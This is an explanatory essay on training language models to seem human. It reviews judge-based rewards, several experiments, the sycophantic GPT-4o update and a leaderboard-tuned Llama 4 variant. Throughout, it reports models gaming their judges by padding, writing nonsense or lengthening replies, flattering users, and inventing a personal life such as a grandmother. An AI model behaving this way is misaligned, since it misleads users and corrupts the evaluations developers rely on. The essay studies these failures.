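
The accurate judge in the example failed because it kept comparing people with an outdated version of the AI. A developer can prevent this by training new judges on the model's latest replies as the model changes.

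*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known version of this idea. One program, the generator, imitates real data, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the real data. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving in response to the other.

For any given generator, the best discriminator estimates the probability that an item is real as h/(h + p), where p is now how often the current generator produces it. The earlier score s therefore becomes log(h/p) instead of log(h/a). Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal end point is p = h, where the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly and the discriminator gives every item a 50% probability of being real. The generator then cannot gain by favouring some items over others,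 and this is the only condition under which copying people exactly is its best strategy.

The three-type example shows how this corrects a caricature. Suppose training against the original judge has produced the model that is slangy 55% of the time. A new judge would learn that people are slangy only 15% of the time, so it would treat slang as a sign of a machine. It would score formal replies highest, because people write them almost four times as often as the new model does. Bordalo and colleagues' account of comparison groups would predict this reversal, since slang was a sign of a human when the comparison was the original AI.

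With a fixed judge, weakening the pull towards the original AI beyond a certain point drives the model past people. If an ideal judge is retrained to stay up to date, the model should instead settle somewhere between the original AI and people, and closer to people as the pull weakens. It would be slangy 6% of the time at β = 1, about 10% at β = 0.25 and about 14% at β = 0.05, compared with 15% for people.

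The updates have to be small, though. Suppose the developer pulls the model towards its latest version instead, retrains the judge after each round and uses β = 0.5. The first round raises slang from 2% to 55%. The new judge penalises slang so heavily that the next round returns it to 2%, and the model alternates between the two indefinitely. At β = 0.25 the swings grow with each round. At β = 2 slang rises smoothly from 2% to 6%, 10% and then 12%, and approaches 15%.

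Goodfellow and colleagues' proof similarly assumes that the discriminator reaches its best performance at every step and that the generator's distribution changes by small enough amounts. It also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, which no real program can. They warn that the generator can collapse onto a few outputs if it is trained for too long without updating the discriminator, a failure they call "the Helvetica scenario".

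### Fixed and retrained judges in practice

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, compared the two approaches directly. To build a model that could play a chatbot's user, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the users' side of real chatbot conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to make it convey all the details of an assigned task, end the conversation at the right time and sound natural.

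Gul and colleagues scored naturalness with a small classifier that compared the simulated user's messages with real ones. A conversation received a reward of 1 if the classifier gave it more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, they retrained the classifier every 25 training steps on both recent and older conversations. They also tried a fixed classifier, two kinds of language-model judge, and no naturalness reward.

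In the table, a conversation passed if at least one of three detectors gave it a score of 50% or more for being human. The last column gives the average score from the strictest detector, a new classifier trained to recognise that simulator.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed | Average score from the strictest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |
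| None | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Language model, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Language model, picking the real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Retrained classifier | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4% |

Rewarding naturalness with a fixed classifier or a language-model judge was worse than not rewarding it at all. In early trials with a fixed classifier, the simulator learned to get the full naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak to prevent this. Gul and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001, so by the formula a 1-point reward would make a conversation e^1000 times more likely relative to one without it.

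The simulator was probably not caricaturing real users when it failed this way, because they needed fewer words than any of the simulators to convey each detail of a task. As its messages grew longer, they became less like people's, and the classifier misjudged them. The three-type example shows that a fixed judge causes problems even when it is accurate. In this experiment, most of the failure seems to have come from the judge's errors on unfamiliar text, which appeared very quickly.

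The retrained classifier clearly worked better, but the simulator did not reach the ideal end point. Its pass rate was only slightly higher than before reinforcement learning, and the strictest detector recognised it more easily. The other rewards may explain this, because training only for the task made the simulator much less natural. Retraining the classifier seems to have prevented most of that loss without making the simulator much more like people overall.

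On some measures, the simulator came very close to real users. Real users did nothing but repeat themselves in 33.3% of their messages, and the simulator did so in 33.0%. But the simulator used 59 words to convey each detail, compared with 34 for real users.

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results with simulated users of a mental health chatbot. They fine-tuned a simulator on real users' messages, trained a classifier to recognise its sessions, and had the classifier choose between alternative messages at the points where the simulator was least convincing. They then trained the simulator on those choices and repeated the process with a new classifier, for three rounds in all.

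Before the first round, members of the team picked the real session from a pair 67% of the time. After the third, they were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing for a test of 100 pairs. Learning to imitate users through ordinary fine-tuning had narrowed the simulator's language, and training it to fool a judge restored most of the variety. The share of two-word phrases in a session that were not repeats was 87% for real users, 73% for the simulator after ordinary fine-tuning, and 84% after the third round.

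Resemblance also made the simulator more useful. Zhu and colleagues used it to test 14 versions of the chatbot, and compared each version's error rate with simulated users to its error rate with real ones. The correlation between the two rates rose from 0.53 before the three rounds to 0.78 after them. New classifiers could still recognise the final simulator better than chance, particularly in longer sessions, and its phrases remained less varied than real users'. The evidence comes from one company's data and a panel of its own staff, but it shows that training on a humanlikeness score can bring a model closer to people.

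### When caricature should not occur

The arithmetic suggests several ways to keep a humanlikeness score from producing a caricature. If the judge is accurate and its scores are in the right units, a pull of β = 1 or more keeps the model between the original AI and people. Small training steps should have a similar effect if the judge stays up to date. A developer can also cap the score, as Wang and colleagues did, to limit the reward for seeming more human than a real person.

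Exaggeration is also limited when most people already have the trait the judge rewards. Bordalo and colleagues note that when two groups are very different, the representative traits tend to be the common ones, as with blond hair among Swedes. Suppose 90% of people answer a greeting in one short line and the original AI usually writes three paragraphs. A model that always wrote one line would win only 55% of its comparisons against people, and it would be far more like people than the original AI. The largest errors arise when the most distinctive human trait is also rare, like slang in the earlier example.

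A model that already writes almost exactly as people do may also be safe, depending on how the judge reports small differences. Suppose the original AI is 54% plain, 14% slangy and 32% formal. The judge then scores the three styles almost equally, and even at β = 0.25 the model uses slang only 18% of the time. But a judge who always picks the higher-scoring reply would still give an always-slangy model a 92.5% win rate, because slang still scores as very slightly more human. A developer who records only which witness won would not see that the difference was tiny.

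Real replies do not come in three types, and no one knows the true frequencies of every phrase, joke and typing error. The formula also describes the result of training to the optimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Training could stop while the model was still becoming more human or after it had gone too far, and developers could not tell which from a rising score.

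## What happened when models were trained to seem human

Researchers have trained several models to seem human, with very different results. In the experiments on simulated users described above, training with fixed judges made Gul and colleagues' simulator less like real users, while training with retrained judges made Zhu and colleagues' simulator more like them. Other groups have since tested a humanlikeness reward on human judges, published the strange replies that such a reward produced, and tried methods that need no judge.

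### A reward for passing as a particular person

Wang and colleagues call their method Turing-RL. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write a particular person's next message. The model saw some of that person's earlier conversations and a short description of how the person writes. One version imitated people chatting with AI assistants, and another imitated Reddit commenters.

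The model first learned to copy real messages by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning came next, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge read the person's earlier conversations, compared the model's reply with the message the person had really sent, and gave a score *s* from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the real message was definitely the person's, 4 meant that the judge could not tell, and 7 meant that the model's reply was definitely the person's. The reward was

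reward = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6

where min{s, 5} is the smaller of *s* and 5. A tie therefore earned 0.5 and a score of 5 earned 0.67, but a 6 or a 7 earned no more than a 5. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a model that seems much more human than real people has probably found a way to exploit the judge. They report that this happened in preliminary experiments and call it reward hacking, but they do not describe the replies.

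The cap still leaves some incentive to overshoot. A score of 5, which means the judge leans towards the model, earns a third more than a tie. Capping the score at 4 would have removed most of that incentive.

Wang and colleagues also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real message. They told the judge to consider whether the reply responded to something in the conversation, whether its purpose was plausible for this person, and whether its wording and length matched the person's earlier messages. Some of the instructions work against caricature. The judge was to penalise sarcastic attacks on claims that nobody had made, and folksy abbreviations such as "'em" if nothing in the person's history or the conversation supported them.

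In one training example, a person asked where rain comes from, and the assistant explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The model predicted that the person would reply "What is the water cycle?", but the person wrote "is it safe to drink the rain". The judge gave the model a 3, worth a reward of 0.33, mainly because this person usually typed in lower case and left out question marks. The same habits would have counted against a reply meant to match someone who punctuated carefully. Jones and Bergen's persona, by contrast, used slang regardless of who the rival witness was.

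To test the results, 360 people read a user's history and picked which of two replies the user had written. The table gives the simulators' win rates. Each rate is based on 600 verdicts and has a margin of error of about five or six points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for seeming human (Turing-RL) | 57% | 50% |

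On Reddit, the humanlikeness reward raised the simulator from well below parity (50%) to parity, but a reward for saying roughly what the real user said worked just as well. On chat, training the simulator to copy real messages had already brought it to parity, and the humanlikeness reward then raised it to 57%. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a perfect copy of the users would have scored 50%.

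Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the training, also slightly favoured the model on chat, with an average score of about 4.3. The overshoot is small. Wang and colleagues treat their human results as a check on broad trends, especially on Reddit, where people found the task harder.

The humanlikeness reward did not make the content of the replies less accurate. When an AI judge compared the replies with the real messages for meaning, Turing-RL did about as well as the simulator trained for similar content, and both did better than the one trained only to copy. But the scores were very low, roughly 5 out of 100 on chat and 3 on Reddit. People can respond to a message in many ways, so even a convincing simulator will rarely match the response they chose.

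Two other results suggest that seeming like a person can be easier than matching what the person does. A version of Turing-RL that saw only the short description, without the earlier conversations, seemed about as human to the AI judge as the full version, but its replies were less similar to the real ones. An AI judge also rated how well chat replies fitted the conversation and the user, and it gave Turing-RL a higher average than the users' own messages. Real people sometimes change the subject or write something that could have come from anyone, so a simulator that did this less often would fit the user's profile better than the user's own messages do.

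Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may learn to exploit any systematic blind spots in the AI judge instead of becoming more like people. Their test on human judges partly addresses this worry, because the gains also appeared there, but it cannot rule out blind spots that people share with the AI judge. Wang and colleagues also did not compare how often the simulators and the real users did things such as leaving out capital letters, so it is unclear whether exaggerated habits explain the extra seven points on chat.

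### A companion chatbot that learned to fool its judges

Blind spots caused much more trouble in a project to build a companion chatbot for Chinese users. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two rewards, one for empathy and one for humanlikeness. The humanlikeness reward was 1 if the judge rated a reply more likely to be written by a human than by a machine, and 0 otherwise.

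The judges were at first general-purpose language models, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became stranger. One reply in the paper's appendix starts by asking "Secular morality?" twice and dismisses it as a shackle. It tells the user that they are free, loved, brave and "the light in my eyes", and ends with "you, you, you".

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this passage to be human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation cited the repetition and broken phrases as signs of someone overcome by emotion, and described AI's emotional writing as usually neater. This is a stereotype of people as more passionate and messy than machines. If the explanation is accurate, which such explanations often are not, the reward was teaching the chatbot to write in repetitive, broken phrases. Such passages would not have fooled people, though, as Zhang and colleagues describe them as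 easy for humans to recognise.

The researchers collected the replies that had fooled a judge and used them as a second test alongside their ordinary test. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Ordinary test | Replies that had fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 50% |
| Their own judge, seeing only the reply | 91% | 91% |
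| Their own judge, seeing the conversation | 89% | 31% |

The general-purpose models scored low in the last column partly because of how the researchers chose the replies. Their scores on the ordinary test are harder to excuse, although these are 2025 models and newer ones are much better at recognising machine writing.

The researchers' own judge that was given only the reply looks best in the table, but using it as a reward led to severe reward hacking. The chatbot's replies sounded natural but did not make sense in the conversation. The judge could not detect this because it did not have the rest of the conversation.

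Zhang and colleagues solved this by training a judge that read the conversation as well as the reply. In some of its training examples, they replaced the last reply in a human conversation with a model's. In others, they replaced the user's last message with one from a different conversation, so the reply no longer followed. The judge therefore had to consider whether a reply made sense as well as how it sounded. It was the only one of their judges that they found usable for reinforcement learning.

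Yet this judge recognised only 31% of the replies that had fooled earlier judges, far fewer than the judge it replaced. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. It may have done badly because those replies came without a conversation, as the "Secular morality" passage does in the appendix. Whatever the reason, accuracy on old exploits did not reliably predict how well a judge would resist being fooled in training, where the chatbot's replies keep changing and new exploits can appear.

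The same thing happened with the empathy reward. One candidate, a 72-billion-parameter reward model called WorldPM, did slightly better than its rival at predicting which of two replies was more empathetic. When the researchers trained the chatbot on its scores, the replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The better replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to favour length itself. Scoring each reply against a good reference answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The rival model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing between a reply and a reference answer, did not cause this problem.

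The humanlikeness judge was also trained on edited human writing. Annotators chatted in pairs over four or five days, and editors then corrected their typing errors, removed verbal tics and sometimes rearranged the order of messages. A judge trained on this text would be unlikely to learn to treat typing errors as human, unlike many judges in Jones and Bergen's games. The traits a model is rewarded for as "human" therefore depend on such decisions about the data.

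Despite this work on the reward, the finished chatbot seems only slightly more humanlike. On the human-likeness scale of CharacterEval, a public test of role-playing, the original model scored 2.85. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 3.08, and reinforcement learning raised it to 3.12. On the team's own test of conversational basics, such as remembering earlier messages and keeping track of who is who, the score fell from 45 to 29 after fine-tuning and recovered only to 35 after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues blame the fall on the large share of role-play in the fine-tuning data.

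### Padding instead of conversation

A judge can also fail when its task is only to compare a reply with what a person said. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the next line of everyday conversations. The judge was the same small model. It scored each line on how close it was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real line's information it contained, not on how human it seemed.

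They had also considered scoring style and intention, but even the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, correlated with people's at only about 0.35 on each.

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, while the model's lines became long and over-accommodating. The model repeated details from the conversation, asked needless questions, copied earlier lines word for word and put several alternative answers in brackets. This makes sense given the scoring, because a reply that includes a bit of everything is more likely to include whatever the person said.

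Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the tricks with filters and a reward for suitable length, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive and slow to use in training. This is some evidence that a stronger judge is harder to exploit. But training had selected those tricks because they worked on the small Qwen judge, and training against Opus 4.5 might have selected others. Wang and colleagues' success with a judge over a hundred times larger than the Qwen judge is also encouraging, although they also used a cap, a length penalty and much more detailed instructions.

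Gandhi and colleagues compared this with training the model directly on the real lines. For each method, they tried one version that replied immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model, including the untrained one, with the real lines and chose the more natural and appropriate line each time.

| Training | Log-probability of real lines | Win rate against real lines |
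|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.8% |

A log-probability closer to zero means the model gives a higher probability to what people really wrote. Training on the judge's score made the real lines less probable, and the model won none of its comparisons. Reasoning made this worse, apparently because it helped the model exploit the judge. When the goal was to predict real lines, reasoning helped.

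Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a version of the last method in the table did worse than Turing-RL according to an AI judge. But they had left out the part that trains the model directly on real replies, because they found training more stable without it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the full method.

### Learning from real users without a judge

Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that copying people may be enough. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this on a much larger scale. They trained models called UserLMs on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the user's side and decide when to end the conversation. Before each conversation, the model received a brief summary of what the user wanted, without the details, so it had to find its own way of asking.

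The UserLMs were compared with ordinary assistants told to act as users. These assistants were instructed to spread their requests over several messages, avoid being wordy and make occasional typing errors without overdoing it. This persona prompt closely resembles those used in Turing tests.

Naous and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted real users' messages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each word or part of a word, so lower is better. On conversations from a separate collection, the larger UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, the smaller one 10.3 and the best other model 20.8. They also measured how rarely users' opening messages reused one another's words. Real users scored 94.0%, the UserLM 94.6% and GPT-4o, playing a user, 74.4%. On this measure, training on people's messages almost exactly reproduced their variety,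 while instructing GPT-4o to write like a person produced much more uniform messages.

A UserLM predicted users better when it was trained from a model that had only been pretrained than when it was trained from an assistant. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulated users. Much of the difference between a chatbot and a person may therefore come from training the chatbot to be an assistant, and a humanlikeness reward applied to an assistant has to undo that training.

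The choice of simulated user affected how capable other systems appeared. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the UserLM did. Being more difficult does not in itself make a simulated user more realistic, but the other measures suggest that the UserLM was.

Imitation also has limits. It narrowed the language of Zhu and colleagues' simulator until they trained the simulator against a judge, and it left Wang and colleagues' Reddit simulator well short of parity. A humanlikeness reward can therefore improve on imitation, at least where imitation falls short.

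### Training pairs that invent a person

Some developers train a model to seem human using ready-made preference pairs instead of a judge, so the result depends on the person or model that wrote the examples. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, built 10,884 pairs without any human answers. They asked the model Llama 3 70B to answer each question twice, first in a natural, conversational way and then formally and impersonally. They labelled the conversational answer as better and trained three small models on the pairs by direct preference optimisation.

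In one pair, the better answer passes on advice from "my grandma", who said not to "sweat the small stuff". In the worse answer, the model says that, as a language model, it has no personal experiences. Ranking the invented grandmother above the true statement teaches a model to claim a life it has not had. Llama wrote both answers, so the difference between them reflects Llama's version of how people talk. Nothing in the data could correct that version if it was exaggerated.

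Volunteers, mostly high-school students and generally not native English speakers, then compared the trained models with the original ones. They found the trained version more human-like about 90% of the time for two of the models and 80% for the third. Çalık and Akkus did not include human answers in the comparison, so these figures don't measure whether the trained models seemed as human-like as real people.

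The original models often announced that they were AI, which gave voters an easy reason to reject them. Çalık and Akkus also removed all emojis before the vote so that the emojis wouldn't identify the models. If the trained models used more emojis than people do, this may have hidden one of the clearest signs of exaggeration. After training, two of the three models scored about nine points lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and the third scored three points lower. Their other scores changed little.

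Both answers in a pair can also come from humans, with a label showing which one people preferred. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used such pairs with four combinations of model and dataset, and measured how far the models' answers were from people's answers to the same questions. Direct preference optimisation moved the answers of unchanged models closer to people's in three of the four cases. When the models had first learned to copy human answers, it moved their answers further away in all four.

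Wang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Their reward brought the Reddit simulator up to parity and pushed the chat simulator, which was already at parity, beyond it. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the preference labels in the other study recorded which answer people liked, and distance and win rate are different measures. But both results fit the idea that rewarding a model for being more human or better liked helps most when the model is still far from resembling people.

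### Caricature, padding and nonsense

A model that has learned a stereotype of people should exaggerate something that people really do more than machines. Most of the failures in these experiments came instead from models finding text that their judges scored wrongly. Gandhi and colleagues' model padded its replies and was excessively polite, although the real lines were short. WorldPM's preference for length was unrelated to seeming human. Echo-N1's irrelevant replies and the long messages from Gul and colleagues' simulator came from things their judges could not see or had misjudged.

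The "Secular morality" passage is close to nonsense, but it also exaggerates emotion and disorder, and Gemini's explanation gave those features as evidence of a human. The invented grandmother is a clearer case of a performed persona, but she was in the training data before any optimisation took place. Çalık and Akkus's experiment therefore shows that people can choose a model trained on a stereotype over an ordinary chatbot, but not that a judge's score will produce a stereotype by itself.

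Turing-RL comes closest to a fair test of that claim, because it used real messages, a capable judge and human verdicts. Its model overshot slightly on one of two tasks and showed no obvious caricature. The design may have prevented caricature, since the judge compared each reply with a particular person's habits and the reward stopped rising at 5. The runs without this cap would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues mention only that the model came to seem more human than people.

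Padding and nonsense are also easier to discover than caricature. Developers can see replies getting longer on a graph, and anyone who reads a few will notice when they stop making sense. But if a simulator used lower case in 90% of its messages, when the users it imitated did so in 60%, its messages would still be believable, and its win rate might go up. These teams introduced filters, penalties and better judges mostly to fix failures they could see, so the shortage of documented caricatures is weak evidence that they did not occur.

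## Whether ordinary preference training produces a performed persona

Companies mostly train assistants to give the answers people prefer, and few train them to pass as human. The people comparing the answers usually know that a machine wrote both. Preference training could still produce a performed persona if people like an assistant that flatters them, chats like a friend or mentions a life it has not had. But people may prefer an assistant that gets to the point and doesn't pretend to be anyone. Training would then move models away from human conversation and towards the careful, explanatory style that people associate with chatbots.

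### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

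One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the result as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

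The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

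OpenAI made several changes at once, including to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. It also doesn't show that users wanted a more human assistant. Constant approval can make a machine easier to recognise as a machine, as it did for listeners to Li and colleagues' voice systems.

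### A model tuned for a leaderboard

A similar problem arose on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a website where people enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, which differed from the version it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

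The experimental version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), while the standard version later ranked 32nd. The gap in quality may be smaller than it sounds, because many models on the site have nearly equal scores. In the more than 2,000 comparisons the site published, the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted its scores for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to fifth place, so voters must also have liked something else, such as its tone or the content of its answers.

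Meta had labelled the model "experimental", and the site did not forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private models on the site before the release. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score helps a company even if the versions are equally good. With 27 equally good versions, luck alone would put the best score about two standard errors above its true value (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score).

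Training on data from the site can improve a model's results much further. Singh and colleagues trained models with varying shares of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those people ask on the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but this experiment doesn't depend on their complaints about how the site treats competing companies.

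The Llama variant supports both ideas about preference training. Emoticons make an answer seem friendlier, but few people write long, formatted answers in a chat. The winning persona in the Turing tests had instructions to keep most replies under five words. Chatbot Arena voters seem to have rewarded a more sociable assistant, which is different from a convincing person.

### What warmth does to accuracy

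A developer can also train an assistant directly to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten versions.

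The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

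Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

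Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this from how people behave. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from human writing may learn the two habits together. If so, making a model friendlier can also give it human habits the developer did not want.

But the loss of accuracy may depend on the training examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the user was disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. This reduced the vulnerability in tests on four models. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in how often their warm models refused harmful requests, perhaps because their test used a different kind of attack.

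Neither experiment trained models on people's preferences. They show what a warm persona can cost, but not whether preference training would produce one.

### Do people prefer text that sounds human?

Turing test results suggest that ordinary training leaves models with a recognisable assistant style. The language models in Jones and Bergen's games usually lost to people when they weren't given a persona, even if they were told to seem human. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and a large Qwen model to write as particular users, the replies tended to be wordy and overly cautious, and they read like an assistant's.

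These results don't show which stage of training is responsible, since supervised fine-tuning alone could teach the style. Finding out whether preferences add to it requires looking at what people choose.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, did this with a measure of human-like tone called HumT. It uses the older language model GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

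HumT = log [P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text)]

"Hello!" gets a positive score because people say hello far more often than things do, while a piece of computer code gets a negative score. The measure uses only the first 300 characters of a text. Four students familiar with the project labelled samples of text as human-like or not, and their labels broadly agreed with the scores. Answers written by people also scored higher than AI answers to the same questions.

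Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections of preference data, with more than 400,000 examples in all. In every collection, preferred answers sounded slightly less human on average than rejected ones. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection with many conversations about values and controversial topics, where the probability ratio was about 4% lower for preferred answers. Replies to greetings were an exception, with preferred replies sounding about 3% more human, although this difference was not statistically significant.

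User preferences can discourage a model from inventing a biography. In one pair of replies to the question "how old are you?", one model said it was 30 years old, and the user preferred the other model's explanation that it was an AI without a physical form. But the two replies came from different early chatbots. Comparing answers to the same request controls for topic but not for quality, so users may have rejected some human-sounding answers because weaker models wrote them.

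A training experiment in the same study avoids part of this problem. Cheng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant and trained it further by direct preference optimisation on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower HumT score. As expected, its answers became less human-sounding. So did those of a comparison model trained on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary preference training can reduce human-like tone, though it comes from one small model and uses answers by older chatbots.

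Annotators showed no clear overall preference between the new model and the original Llama when they compared answers to 500 requests where the new model's tone was clearly less human. They preferred the new model in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. Some annotators liked the original for being friendly and engaging. Others found the new model more direct, or objected to an AI that apologised or pretended to care.

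It matters what HumT counts as human. Cheng and colleagues' examples of extremely human-like tone include an answer that opens with "Happy to help!" and is only "pretty sure" about the capital of Malawi. A judge in a Turing test would probably recognise "Happy to help!" as a chatbot's phrase. Someone who rejects such an opening may be rejecting a chatbot's imitation of friendliness, and a plain answer could be closer to what a person would have written.

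The same study measured warmth by comparing how probable a text is after phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". Preferred answers were slightly less warm and more socially distant. Ibrahim and colleagues used this measure to check their own training, so their training increased a quality that preferred answers had slightly less of. Training only on those five collections would probably not have produced their warm models.

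This seems to conflict with what happened to GPT-4o, but the two signals differ. In most of these collections, people compared two answers, often to a request for information, where pleasantries take up space. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer in their own conversation, perhaps after asking for advice about their life. Sycophancy also doesn't require a warm tone, since an assistant can use formal prose to tell users they are right.

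Developers can also encourage a human tone through the tests they use. In the chat section of RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, the correct answer tended to sound more human. For example, it might open with "Sure, I can help with that!" while the other answer went straight to the point. That section made up a quarter of the total score. But in one set of mathematical comparisons, 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I" and almost none of the right ones did.

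### A preference for typical text

Preference training can also narrow what a model writes, whether or not people want it to sound human. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. They propose that the score an answer receives is

score = true usefulness + α × log(b)

Here b is the probability that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, assigns to the answer. The number α measures the bias. If it is above zero, people rate answers higher for being typical.

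A test of this used 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. Each pair answered the same request, and human raters had judged both answers equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both reliably above zero. Some of this preference may not be bias, because a clearly written answer can be both more predictable and more useful.

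If training starts from the base model and includes the usual penalty β for moving away from it, the result among equally useful answers is

p ∝ b^(1 + α/β)

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows how the bias would change the base model's answers in the earlier invented example if the model had learned to write exactly as people do.

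| Strength of typicality bias | Plain | Slangy | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as people) | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| α = β | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| α = 5β | 97% | under 1% | 3% |

In that example, training on a humanlikeness score made the model overuse slang, exaggerating what is distinctive about people. Typicality bias exaggerates what is common instead, so it nearly eliminates slang, which people use less than plain language. Both make the model less varied than people.

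A model that writes very typical replies can also be judged human more often than people are. In that example, people write formal replies 30% of the time, and the accurate judge rates plain replies above formal ones, so a model that always wrote plain replies would win 57.5% of its comparisons with people. Similarly, people judged artificial faces to be human partly because the faces looked so average.

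The estimates of α do not show how strong this narrowing is in practice, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. "Typical" also means likely given all the text the base model was trained on, so the typical answer to a factual question could resemble an encyclopaedia entry rather than the way people chat.

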